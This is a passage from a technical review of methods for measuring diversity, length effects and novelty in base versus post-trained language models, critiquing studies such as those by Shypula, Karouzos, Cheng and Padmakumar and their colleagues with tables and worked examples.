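Among valid programs alone, those from preference-tuned models were less varied than those from SFT models (effect size −1.31). Preference-tuned models were still more diverse overall because they produced enough additional valid programs. This comparison did not include base models, so it is unclear whether their valid programs were more varied than the chat models'.

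As printed, the pairwise version of the programming measure counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so anyone reusing it should check how it treats failures. A model that wrote the same valid program in half its attempts and failed in the other half would score about 0.5, despite producing only one distinct valid program. This probably did not affect the published results, because Shypula and colleagues used the simple count for most experiments and needed the pairwise version only for valid programs.

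### Mixed results on stories

For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts from the Reddit forum collection WritingPrompts. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score for a pair was

quality(a) × quality(b) × (1 − similarity(a, b)).

They report that preference-tuned models beat both base and SFT models on this score, but the raw figures are less clear-cut. The table shows scores, multiplied by 100, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models prompted without examples.

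| Model | Quality | Diversity, unadjusted | Diversity, quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

The base model beat Llama-Instruct easily and the full Tulu recipe narrowly, while the SFT model beat all three. Across all model sizes and prompt formats, the preference-tuned Tulu models beat their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons, but Meta's chat models lost to their base models in 10 of 12. The training recipe evidently matters more than whether a model has had preference training.

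The claim that reinforcement learning beats SFT on stories looks unreliable. The summary table reports a very large effect size of 2.76, but in the table of raw scores the SFT model was ahead in five of the nine matched pairs, so one of the two tables probably contains an error.

The formula also determines how much quality counts relative to variety. It multiplies two quality scores, so doubling the quality of every story quadruples the result. This is why the base model and the full Tulu recipe scored about the same, even though the base model's stories were nearly three times as varied. Counting quality only once would give the base model about 0.34 and the Tulu model about 0.19. Neither version is obviously right, but a reader who discards weak stories at a glance would probably prefer the second, which penalises them less.

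### How much of the loss is lost errors

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the diversity lost by removing errors from the diversity lost among correct answers. They tested the Olmo 3 models on six tasks with checkable answers, measuring the average embedding distance among all 16 answers to a problem, then among the correct answers alone if there were at least two. If post-training reduced the distance by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct answers, 60% of the loss would persist among correct answers, and the researchers would attribute the remaining 40% to the removal of errors.

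| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Maths, three sets of problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Post-training mostly removed errors on HumanEval, but on IFEval it mostly narrowed the range of correct answers. The HumanEval result may understate this narrowing because it relies on embeddings made for ordinary text. A comparison of program structure suggested that the correct solutions had become more alike. However, the two scores Karouzos and colleagues give for this comparison, 0.53 for the Think models and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, come from different benchmarks.

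On school maths, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi Score of 1.7, and the post-trained models' had scores of 1.3 to 1.6. The base model averaged about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, against about 15 for the others. Because the Vendi Score rises with the number of answers, the gap would be wider if the models had equal numbers of correct answers. Even so, 1.7 is close to the minimum of 1, so the base model's correct answers had little variety to lose.

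This kind of comparison should use the same problems for both models. A base model tends to get at least two correct answers on the easier problems, which may allow more or fewer methods than the hard ones. Averaging each model over only the problems it solved would mix that difference with the effect of post-training.

In Choraria and colleagues' maths test, much of the base models' variety came from wrong solutions, while the instruction-tuned models' right and wrong solutions were about equally varied. Group size could explain part of the difference in variety between the base models' wrong and right solutions, because the researchers calculated a separate Vendi Score for each group and do not describe equalising the number of solutions.

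These findings are compatible with those of Shypula and colleagues. Among equal numbers of valid answers, a chat model's contain more repeats than a base model's. But the chat model can still produce more distinct valid answers per 16 requests because nearly all its answers are valid.

Varied errors can also be useful. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers improved accuracy by 15% for the RL-Zero model trained on maths, but by only 7% for the Think model with its reasoning switched off. They attribute the larger gain to the RL-Zero model's correct answers, which were twice as varied. But a majority vote uses only final answers, which are normally the same for all correct solutions to an algebra problem. Voting works best when the wrong answers differ, so varied mistakes may explain the gain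 better than varied correct methods.

### Why more randomness brings more errors

A higher temperature makes a chat model's answers more varied but also less reliable. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using 14 language models. It defines validity as the total probability that a model gives to valid answers, and diversity as the effective number of valid answers the model uses, divided by the number that exist. For example, if a model asked to pick a random US state gives a real one 90% of the time, but spreads those answers over the equivalent of five equally likely states, its validity is 0.9 and its diversity is 5/50, or 0.1. Keeping the two numbers separate avoids having to decide how much validity a gain in diversity is worth. However, calculating diversity this way requires a complete list of valid answers, which does not exist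 for jokes or stories.

The researchers found two problems in the models' next-token probabilities. A few valid tokens hold most of the probability, and among the less likely tokens, valid and invalid ones are mixed together. Raising the temperature takes probability from the most likely tokens and gives much of it to invalid ones, because there are so many of them.

In an example from Qwen3.5-35B, no cut-off by token rank could keep all the good story openings without admitting bad ones. The researchers forced the model to continue from the word fragment "In" with tokens of different ranks, then let it finish normally. The token ranked 201st led to a story set in "Obsidian City", and a judge scored the story 10 out of 10. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. The token ranked 42,273rd led to another story that scored 10.

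The problem was simpler for US states. With Llama 3.1 8B, keeping exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones gave perfect validity and diversity, so the valid tokens ranked above all the invalid ones. Ordinary sampling methods failed because they could not determine where the valid tokens ended.

Losses also accumulate over an answer. If a strict cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten branching points, only 11% of the valid answers remain reachable. A looser cut-off keeps more valid answers reachable but also lets through more bad tokens, any one of which can spoil an answer.

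To estimate how much variety the cut-offs hide, the researchers restricted the first two tokens of each answer to those they had labelled valid, then let the model continue as usual. They compared this with the best settings for ordinary methods that kept validity at 0.8 or higher. Average embedding distance was 0.40 with the restriction, 0.33 with the best ordinary method (top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens), and 0.25 with no cut-off. Some of the gain probably came from choosing evenly among the labelled tokens, since that also flattens the top of the probability distribution. Still, the researchers restricted only two tokens, and the model could write good, different answers from many unlikely openings. This supports the view that much of a chat model's missing variety is suppressed rather than lost, although the experiment did not test whether a prompt can restore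 it.

### Adjusting for quality

The simplest adjustment is a validity threshold, which discards every answer below a chosen standard. It works well when a program can check the answers, but for open questions someone has to choose the standard. Banayeeanzade and colleagues required a score of at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. Their judge, a Qwen model, agreed with human labels 81% of the time and with GPT-5.4 73% of the time. A story beginning "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" scored 8, so it would fail, even though the rest is coherent and imaginative.

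A strict quality threshold can also leave too few outputs to compare. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 mini chose stories from the final Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time. A threshold that most chat-model stories barely passed might remove nearly all of the base model's stories.

Quality weighting avoids a sharp line. *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, the comparison of prompts for one answer, two answers and all possible answers, introduces a measure called diversity coverage. For B answers, it is

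coverage = (sum of the quality scores of the different answers) / (B × highest possible quality).

Each repeated idea counts once, and unlike utility_k, the score does not depend on the order of the answers. But it depends heavily on how the quality model scores failures. In the bakery example, suppose usable names score 8 out of 10 and failures score 1. The base model's five usable names and seven different failures total 47, for a coverage of 29%, and the chat model's six names total 48, for a coverage of 30%. If failures score 2 instead, the base model's coverage rises to 34%, above the chat model's, although its answers are the same.

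In practice, too, many mediocre answers can produce higher coverage than fewer, better ones. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports coverage for 18 models, with 50 answers to each WildChat prompt. The model with the highest overall coverage, 23.8%, had only a billion parameters and gave 42.6 different answers with an average quality of 2.9. Picking one of the 18 models at random for each prompt gave 27.8 different answers with a higher average quality of 3.6, but coverage was only 18.1%. Reporting the number of different answers and their average quality alongside coverage makes this visible.

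Comparing equal numbers of valid answers avoids having to decide how to weigh diversity against quality, but it takes more sampling. If 37.5% of a base model's answers are valid, collecting 16 valid ones takes about 43 requests. The comparison also doesn't show how many answers were invalid, so the share of valid answers needs reporting too. If the base model produces no valid answers to some questions, dropping those questions makes it look better than it is.

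### Curves instead of single scores

Temperature changes both quality and diversity, so testing two models at the same temperature may favor whichever one works better at that setting. On the programming tasks, Shypula and colleagues found that effective diversity fell at both very low and very high temperatures. Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise warn that different sampling methods perform best at different temperatures. A fairer test is to run each model at several temperatures and plot diversity against quality. If one model's curve is higher throughout, that model is more diverse at every level of quality.

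Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, used such curves to test a training method. Standard preference training uses a single penalty to keep the chat model close to its starting point and to preserve some variety. Their method weights these two functions separately. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO and with the new method, then measured the diversity of 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. The new method did better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine plots, and on six it did better than every sampling method they tried.

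The same approach would suit a comparison between a base model and a prompted chat model, but it takes many samples. Comparing a base model, a chat model with a plain request and a chat model with one new prompt takes 36,000 answers if each is given 40 questions and sampled 50 times per question at each of six temperatures. The curves may also cross, with the base model offering more variety when occasional nonsense is acceptable and the chat model offering more when nearly every answer has to be good. In that case neither model is more varied overall, and the researcher has to state which level of quality the user needs.

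That level depends partly on how much a failure matters. Slocum and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at maths problems, where one correct solution was enough. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school maths problems, the more varied model beat it by 10% at 128 attempts, because extra failures carried no penalty. Failures would matter more to someone who had to read 128 slogans by hand.

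### When judges mistake the ordinary for the good

These adjustments all rely on a measure of quality, and many such measures favour typical text. A reward model trained on people's choices, for example, will probably learn their preference for familiar-sounding replies. This can greatly affect a diversity comparison. Suppose a base model gives ten good, different metaphors, four of them unusual, and a chat model gives six, one of them unusual. The true retention is 60%. If the judge scores every unusual metaphor just below the quality threshold, the base model is left with six and the chat model with five, and measured retention rises to 83%.

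Majority taste causes a related problem. Slocum and colleagues show that if a share p of people prefer one of two answers, ideal preference training gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × (share who prefer it)^(1/β),

where the reference probability comes from the model before preference training and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. If 80% of people prefer one answer, both start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the popular answer about a million times as often as the other. A reward model trained on the same people's choices will also score the popular answer higher. Using that reward model to adjust for quality then treats the loss of the minority's favourite as an improvement.

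Some tests count typicality as part of quality. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) has a judge rate biographies for coherence, insight and how likely they are to come from Wikipedia. The last criterion makes sense for imitating Wikipedia, but an equivalent one for jokes would penalise originality. One of Slocum and colleagues' three quality measures is a response's probability under the model before preference training, which rewards typical text even more directly.

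Poor quality can also distort a judge's diversity ratings. Slocum and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate how much the content of four responses differed. At the highest temperatures, when many responses were close to gibberish, its ratings fell while embedding distance kept rising. Ratings of how much perspectives and style varied sometimes fell too. By contrast, when Shypula and colleagues used a judge of program similarity, its diversity scores followed temperature closely and did not seem to reflect quality. It is therefore hard to predict whether a judge will overrate or underrate the diversity of base-model text.

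If a judge already rates bad answers as less diverse, multiplying its rating by a quality score penalises them twice. It is safer to have one judge assess each answer separately for validity, then give a second judge only the answers that passed to group by idea. A person should also read about 50 of the rejected base-model answers. If many of them are odd but usable, the validity judge has been removing the variety the test was meant to measure.

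## Comparing models whose outputs differ in length

Chat models usually write longer answers than their base models, and length affects almost every diversity score. A model can therefore seem more or less varied than another, depending on the score, only because it writes more.

### How length affects each kind of score

Longer texts reuse more words, which lowers Distinct-n, and the EAD correction barely helps with a small set of short answers. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) give an extreme example in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*. They had two chat models each write 150 texts in Hausa and 150 in Fongbe, two West African languages, and scored each text by its type-token ratio, another name for Distinct-1.

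| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, range over tasks | 0.81–0.96 | 0.46–0.71 |
| Words per text, Hausa | 32 | 155 |
| Words per text, Fongbe | 18 | 119 |
| Different words per text, Hausa | 27 | 93 |
| Different words per text, Fongbe | 16 | 57 |

Gemini had a much higher ratio than GPT-4o Mini, but its texts contained less than a third as many different words. Adjovi and colleagues also report totals of 13,895 "unique" Hausa words for GPT-4o Mini and 3,977 for Gemini. These totals match the sum of the vocabularies of the individual texts, so they seem to include a word once for every text that uses it. They don't measure how many different words each model used overall.

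Scores that compare texts with one another depend less on length than type-token scores do. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, type-token scores correlated strongly with length, pairwise similarity scores correlated moderately, and Self-BLEU correlated only weakly, though the Self-BLEU scores barely varied.

Embeddings lose more detail from long texts, which can make those texts look too similar. Suppose an answer's embedding is the average of its sentences' vectors, and each sentence's vector combines a part that all the answers share with an equally strong part of its own. Averaging partly cancels out the sentences' own parts, so two answers of n sentences each have an average cosine similarity of about n/(n + 1). That is 0.50 for one-sentence answers and 0.91 for ten-sentence answers, even though the individual sentences are equally varied. Real embedding models are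 more complicated, so the size of the effect will differ.

Some embedding scores favour long texts. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) give the example of a creativity score that averages the distances between the words in a story and tends to rise with the story's length.

A judge is also more likely to call two long stories different because they contain more details that could differ. Suppose it treats two stories as the same only if they match on every feature it notices, and each feature independently matches 80% of the time. Stories with two features would count as the same 64% of the time, but stories with ten would do so only 11% of the time. According to *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), there is no reliable way to adjust a judge's scores for length afterwards.

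### Entropy over whole answers

A model's token probabilities provide another measure of variety, which needs no embeddings or judge. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and its exponential is an effective number, as in the Vendi Score. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, define Canopy Entropy as the joint entropy of an answer's length and its text:

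CE = H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X).

Here X is the prompt, N is the number of tokens and Y is the text. The length uncertainty, H(N | X), measures how unpredictable the stopping point is. The content uncertainty, H(Y | N, X), measures how unpredictable the text is once the length is known. To estimate the total, the researchers add up the entropy of each next-token choice in an answer, including the choice to stop, then average over many answers.

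An output's total uncertainty grows with its length because each extra token adds more. If each token is an even choice between two words, there are about a thousand possible ten-token outputs and about a million possible twenty-token ones.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses a related per-token measure, the branching factor. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible choices at each step.

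Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that writes short and long essays equally often. Short essays have two words, each chosen evenly from 100 options, and long essays have ten words, each chosen evenly from two options. The branching factor is about 14 because it gives every essay equal weight. Generation perplexity, a version that gives every token equal weight, is only about 4 because most tokens come from long essays. The Canopy Entropy is 8.8, equivalent to 6,400 equally likely essays, and length uncertainty contributes 0.7 of it.

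Yang and colleagues found that a model's choices usually narrow as its answer goes on, so a per-token average can still depend on length. Suppose a model has four plausible choices for each of the first 50 tokens and 1.5 for each later one. Its branching factor is 2.4 if it stops after 100 tokens and 1.7 if it stops after 500.

Comparing models at the same position in the text avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues tested Llama models and found that the branching factor was two to five times lower overall for chat models than for base models. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the chat model, a gap that differences in length cannot explain.

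### Fewer choices per token, but more tokens

Cheng and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models on maths, coding, sentence completion and story generation. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, choosing each token from the 100 most probable. The table shows the results for story generation, with average lengths calculated from the paper's figures for Canopy Entropy and generation perplexity.

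| Model | Branching factor, base → chat | Canopy Entropy, base → chat | Average tokens, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 → 2.1 | 445 → 454 | 350 → 550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 → 3.1 | 1,320 → 471 | 660 → 440 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.7 → 2.2 | 692 → 892 | 330 → 1,120 |

The branching factor fell in all 12 combinations of model and task. Canopy Entropy fell in 10, barely changed for Qwen's stories and rose by 29% for Gemma's. Gemma's chat version had far fewer choices per token, but its answers were more than three times as long. Length uncertainty contributed very little, because with a limit of 4,000 tokens it cannot exceed 8.3, which is under 2% of any total in the table.

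The rise for Gemma is fragile. It shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 points, when the researchers kept the 5,000 most probable tokens instead of 100. The 100-token cut-off had removed more of the base model's uncertainty than the chat model's. When they put five worked examples in the prompt, Canopy Entropy fell in all 12 combinations. The example answers were short, so the chat models wrote shorter stories, while the base models often generated further questions and answers after the story.

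Prompt format also affected the original test. Base models sometimes continued a request as if it were unfinished text, and often stopped after a fragment. When asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, Qwen's base model produced half a sentence about how to "entice donors". Part of the difference in length therefore comes from a prompt format that suited the base models poorly.

### Does the remaining uncertainty produce more variety?

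Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's longer answers to a prompt had more or less entropy per token than its shorter ones. For base models, longer answers usually had less. The correlation between length and entropy per token was higher for the chat model than for the base model in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in nine when the prompt included worked examples. For Qwen's stories, the correlation was −0.27 for the base model and 0.16 for the chat model.

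The researchers interpret this as a sign that chat models' long answers stay informative. But entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, not how much a reader learns from it. Some of the base models' long answers may also have been repetitive loops, which have very low entropy.

The team then used a regression to relate entropy per token to the average embedding distance between answers, controlling for length, task, prompt and model family. The slope was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for chat models. They conclude that chat models convert uncertainty into semantic diversity more efficiently than base models.

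The chat models' steeper slope does not mean that their answers were more varied. The same regression had a negative coefficient for fine-tuning, which the team interprets as less diversity at the same length and entropy. Part of the steeper slope may be due to the different ranges of the data. Average branching factors ran from 1.0 to 3.1 for chat models and from 1.2 to 9.5 for base models. If diversity rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, chat models would have the steeper slope even if both kinds of model followed the same curve.

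The chat models' advantage was smaller when GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, grouped answers by meaning. Their slope was 1.7 times the base models', compared with 2.8 to 5.2 times in the other checks. This check comes closest to counting ideas, but a slope doesn't show how many ideas either group of models produced.

Entropy alone cannot show how varied a model's content is. Suppose one model always tells the same joke but chooses evenly among four synonyms in each of ten places. It can produce about a million texts, and its content uncertainty is 13.9 nats. Another model chooses evenly among 20 different jokes with fixed wording, so its content uncertainty is 3.0 nats. If the jokes are about the same length, both Canopy Entropy and the branching factor would be higher for the model with one joke.

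### A comparison at matched lengths

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared scores before and after controlling for length. They had the base and chat versions of three models answer multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and write five explanations for each answer. The chat versions wrote longer explanations in all nine comparisons.

The chat models also concentrated more probability on one answer in every comparison and stated higher confidence when asked. But confidence was a poor guide to diversity. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Mistral's chat version usually combined greater certainty with a higher Distinct-2 but lower diversity by Self-BLEU.

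For the controlled test, the researchers kept only CommonsenseQA questions where the base and chat models chose the same answer. They paired explanations by length and shortened the longer one in each pair to match the other. The table shows the change from base to chat model, with Self-BLEU subtracted from 1 so that a negative change means less diversity.

| Model | Distinct-2, all | Distinct-2, controlled | 1 − Self-BLEU, all | 1 − Self-BLEU, controlled |
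|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.034 | −0.001 | −0.080 | −0.036 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.031 | +0.050 | −0.088 | −0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.022 | +0.053 | −0.041 | −0.012 |

The controls reduced the fall in Self-BLEU diversity for every chat model, by between about 20% and 70%. It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from controlling for length, because the controlled test also required matching answers and used fewer questions.

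The two scores may disagree because base models repeat themselves within a single explanation, which lowers Distinct-2, while Self-BLEU counts only overlap between explanations. Both scores measure wording, so the results don't show whether the chat models gave fewer reasons.

### What each remedy distorts

A length limit in the prompt changes the task. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) asked models to write no more words than a person had written, rounded up to the nearest ten. For Llama 3.3 70B, this limit lowered the compression ratio from 2.77 to 2.57, while a detailed persona lowered it only to 2.71. A score based on similarity of meaning moved only from 0.57 to 0.55. If a prompt also shortens the answers, a researcher could easily mistake the lower compression ratio for greater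 diversity. Base models are also unlikely to obey a word limit reliably, so they would need examples of the right length.

**Truncation** makes texts equally long but keeps only their openings. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles had a higher compression ratio than the summaries from five of six models, so the articles looked more repetitive. After the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, the articles looked less repetitive than the summaries from all six models. Truncation also gives more weight to stock openings and misses later repetition or plot differences. Adding a model with shorter answers can mean recalculating every other model's score.

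**Matching answers by length** keeps whole texts. Deshpande and colleagues used it to choose pairs of training stories whose lengths differed by at most five words. An earlier method without this limit had selected "diverse" stories that were 50 words shorter on average than the ones it rejected. Matching works poorly if the two models' lengths barely overlap. Pairing stories from Gemma's base and chat models, for example, would favour unusually long base-model stories and unusually short chat-model ones.

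Deshpande and colleagues also ranked each story's diversity score from 0 to 9 against the scores of other stories with the same number of words. This avoids discarding answers, but the rank depends on the reference collection. Theirs contained 800,000 stories from two models, so the ranks may be unreliable for rambling base-model text.

**Regression on length** uses all the answers, but has to extrapolate where only one model wrote answers of a given length. It can also remove a real effect of post-training. If a chat model has learned to add a different subplot to each story, controlling for length may remove the variety those subplots provide. Answers of equal length can still differ in other ways, since a short base-model answer may be a fragment while a short chat-model answer is complete.

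**Reducing each answer to its core idea** is the best remedy when the question is about ideas. A person or a language model summarises each answer in one short sentence, and researchers compare only those sentences. This discards differences in style and detail, and a language model may summarise different stories in the same conventional terms. A chat model can also put several ideas in one long answer, such as three metaphors instead of one, so researchers should decide beforehand whether to keep only the main idea or all of them.

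Variation in length can itself be a kind of diversity, and any method that equalises length would hide it. In Cheng and colleagues' data, chat models' answers to the same prompt varied less in length than base models' answers did.

The simplest precaution is to use requests with naturally short answers, such as names, slogans or one-sentence metaphors. For longer answers, researchers should publish the range of answer lengths for every model and prompt, and report scores both with and without a length control. The uncontrolled score measures the diversity of the answers users receive, while the controlled one estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

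## Measuring novelty against existing text and other answers

A chat model that compares time to a river, a thief, a healer, a sculptor and a train has given five different answers, all of which most readers have met before. A model that compares time to a rubber band five times has only one idea, but a fresher one. The first set is more diverse and the second is more novel. Diversity depends on how a model's answers differ from one another, while novelty depends on how they differ from something outside the set. (*NoveltyBench*, despite its name, measures diversity.)

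That outside text can be the model's training data, answers by people, or answers by models, and the choice can reverse which model appears more novel. In the earlier example of two equally diverse models, the base model compared time to a river, a thief or a rubber band, and the chat model compared it to a river, a thief or a weaver. When the chat model's images are the reference, 20% of the base model's answers are novel and none of the chat model's are. When the base model's images are the reference, 50% of the chat model's answers are novel and none of the base model's are.

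### Differing from the training text

The usual test counts how many of an answer's n-grams appear nowhere in the training data. The result depends on n because almost every pair of words appears somewhere in the data, while very few long sequences do. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar found that text from Pythia models was less novel than human text for n above 4 but more novel for smaller n.

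Random words would pass this test easily, so Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, combine it with a quality score. Their measure is the harmonic mean of originality, which is the share of n-grams unseen in training, and quality, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

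The score is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which stays close to the lower of the two, so strange wording can't make up for a bad answer. An answer with an originality of 0.6 and a quality of 0.9 scores 0.72. One with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.3 scores 0.45, although the ordinary average would be 0.60.

The first version of the paper, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), covers four base models and one chat model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, all with public training data. Each model completed simple stories, wrote single lines of poetry to instructions, and solved practical problems with everyday objects, giving one answer to each of 250 prompts per task. The researchers searched the pretraining and post-training data. GPT-4o rated quality, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62. The table compares the base and chat versions of OLMo 7B, with n set to 6.

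| Task | Quality, base → chat | Originality, base → chat | Novelty, base → chat | Novelty of reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.87 | 0.32 → 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Practical problems | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.86 |

The chat model scored higher on every measure, and its poetry also outscored the reference answers. Padmakumar and colleagues treat those references as average human writing. This is wrong for the reference stories, which come from TinyStories, a collection that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote.

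Novelty is lower than the average quality and originality scores would suggest. For the base model's poetry, the harmonic mean of the two averages, 0.39 and 0.57, would be 0.47, but novelty is only 0.32. The researchers calculate the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging, so many of the base model's lines must have scored high on one measure and low on the other.

These results are compatible with mode collapse, since one answer per prompt can't show whether a model repeats itself.

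The final version, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds the OLMo-2 models and draws more cautious conclusions. Only some base models produced less novel text than people did. Post-training and larger model size still reliably raised novelty, but they did so by improving quality. The first version had reported that post-training raised originality too. Switching from OLMo 7B to OLMo-2 7B, a better base model of the same size, did raise originality.

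Prompts and sampling settings had much smaller effects. In the first version, the researchers raised the base model's temperature from 0.5 to 2.0. Originality kept rising while quality eventually fell, so novelty peaked at an intermediate temperature that varied by task. They also gave the base model especially novel examples to follow. They asked the chat model directly for novelty and also tried denial prompting, which rules out approaches the model has already used. These prompts tended to make answers slightly more original but slightly lower in quality.

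Comparing a model's answers with its training data reveals little about whether a prompt can restore variety. If a prompt led the model to replace half of its "time is a river" metaphors with "time is a thief," its answers would be more diverse but no more novel by this measure, because both phrases are in the training data.

The choice of reference text may also explain a conflict with earlier work, which used a measure called the Creativity Index and found that n-gram originality fell after RLHF. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Creativity Index searches a large collection of web text, while they searched each model's own training data. The first version of their paper included only one pair of base and chat models, so other differences between the studies could also be responsible.

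### Searching by meaning

An answer that paraphrases a web page can still count as original when novelty is measured by n-grams. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore searched the training text by meaning in *Un-Attributability*, the first version of *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*. They split the pretraining data of the small SmolLM and SmolLM2 models into passages of up to 512 tokens and computed an embedding for each. For every answer, they retrieved the 100 nearest passages and used a more precise model to find the best match. They then divided the similarity of that match by the corresponding figure for a reference text, usually a human one. A ratio below 1 means the answer is further from the training data than the reference text is.

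The chat versions of SmolLM2 gave more novel answers than the base versions on school maths and rewriting tasks, as they did on the TruthfulQA questions. Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers to the questions and maths problems, so mistakes did not produce the result. But the larger chat model had 649 correct maths answers and its base model had 394, so the two sets came from partly different problems. The search also seems to have covered only pretraining data. If so, an answer the chat model copied from its instruction-tuning examples would have looked novel.

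### Unseen phrases and creative ones

The main objection to n-gram novelty is that a phrase can be new without being good. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Death of the Novel(ty)* with 26 professional writers, who read fiction passages of about 400 words each. Fifty passages came from New Yorker stories, and OLMo 7B and OLMo-2 32B each generated 25 more from summaries of the human passages.

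The researchers split the passages at punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. Three writers read each passage and judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, made sense in context and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Including a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 judgments of 2,783 expressions. To measure n-gram novelty, the researchers calculated how improbable each expression was, given the word sequences in the training data.

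Each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. Even so, about 91% of the judgments on expressions in the most novel quarter were negative. This counts less against the measure than it seems to, because the writers called only about 7% of all expressions original.

More seriously, the measure missed a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative, because their n-gram novelty was below average. For example, one writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as vivid and foreshadowing, though it uses ordinary phrases.

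Novel phrases fitted their context as often as familiar ones in the human passages, but less often in the models' passages. With each standard deviation of novelty, the odds of fitting fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. GPT-5, for instance, had a character say blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The odds of an expression being judged creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for people, though each model wrote only five passages.

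A quality score like the one in Padmakumar and colleagues' measure should catch phrases that don't fit, provided the judge notices them. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a few examples and asked it to find the expressions that writers had marked. Its F1 score out of 100 was 41 for original expressions and 14 for expressions that didn't fit their context, compared with 10 and 2 for random guessing. A model judge may therefore give too much credit to text that is merely odd.

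### Differing from human answers

Some tests require an answer that differs from known human solutions. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines eight existing creativity tests, including two of this kind, one in mathematics and one in programming. It sorts the tests' 17 measures into three groups: quality (how well answers do the task), novelty (how far they depart from ordinary answers) and diversity (how widely they spread over the valid answers).

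Hou and colleagues ran the tests on 17 chat models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Models that scored well on quality or diversity in one kind of task tended to do so in others, but novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with the rest. They attribute this to novelty meaning different things in different tests. It can mean solving a maths problem by a method that is not among the reference solutions, finding an unusual use for a bottle, or writing paragraphs that share few n-grams with web text. An average of the three would be hard to interpret because a model could raise it in any of these ways.

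The weak correlations are a good reason to report quality, novelty and diversity separately, as *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Sen et al., 2026) does. A combined creativity score could rise after post-training just because the chat model writes better, even as its range of ideas shrinks.

Human reference solutions are also limited because there are usually only a few of them. If a problem comes with three solutions, a fourth method counts as novel even if thousands of students would think of it.

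### Plots that models keep reusing

The third option is to compare an answer with what models usually write. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

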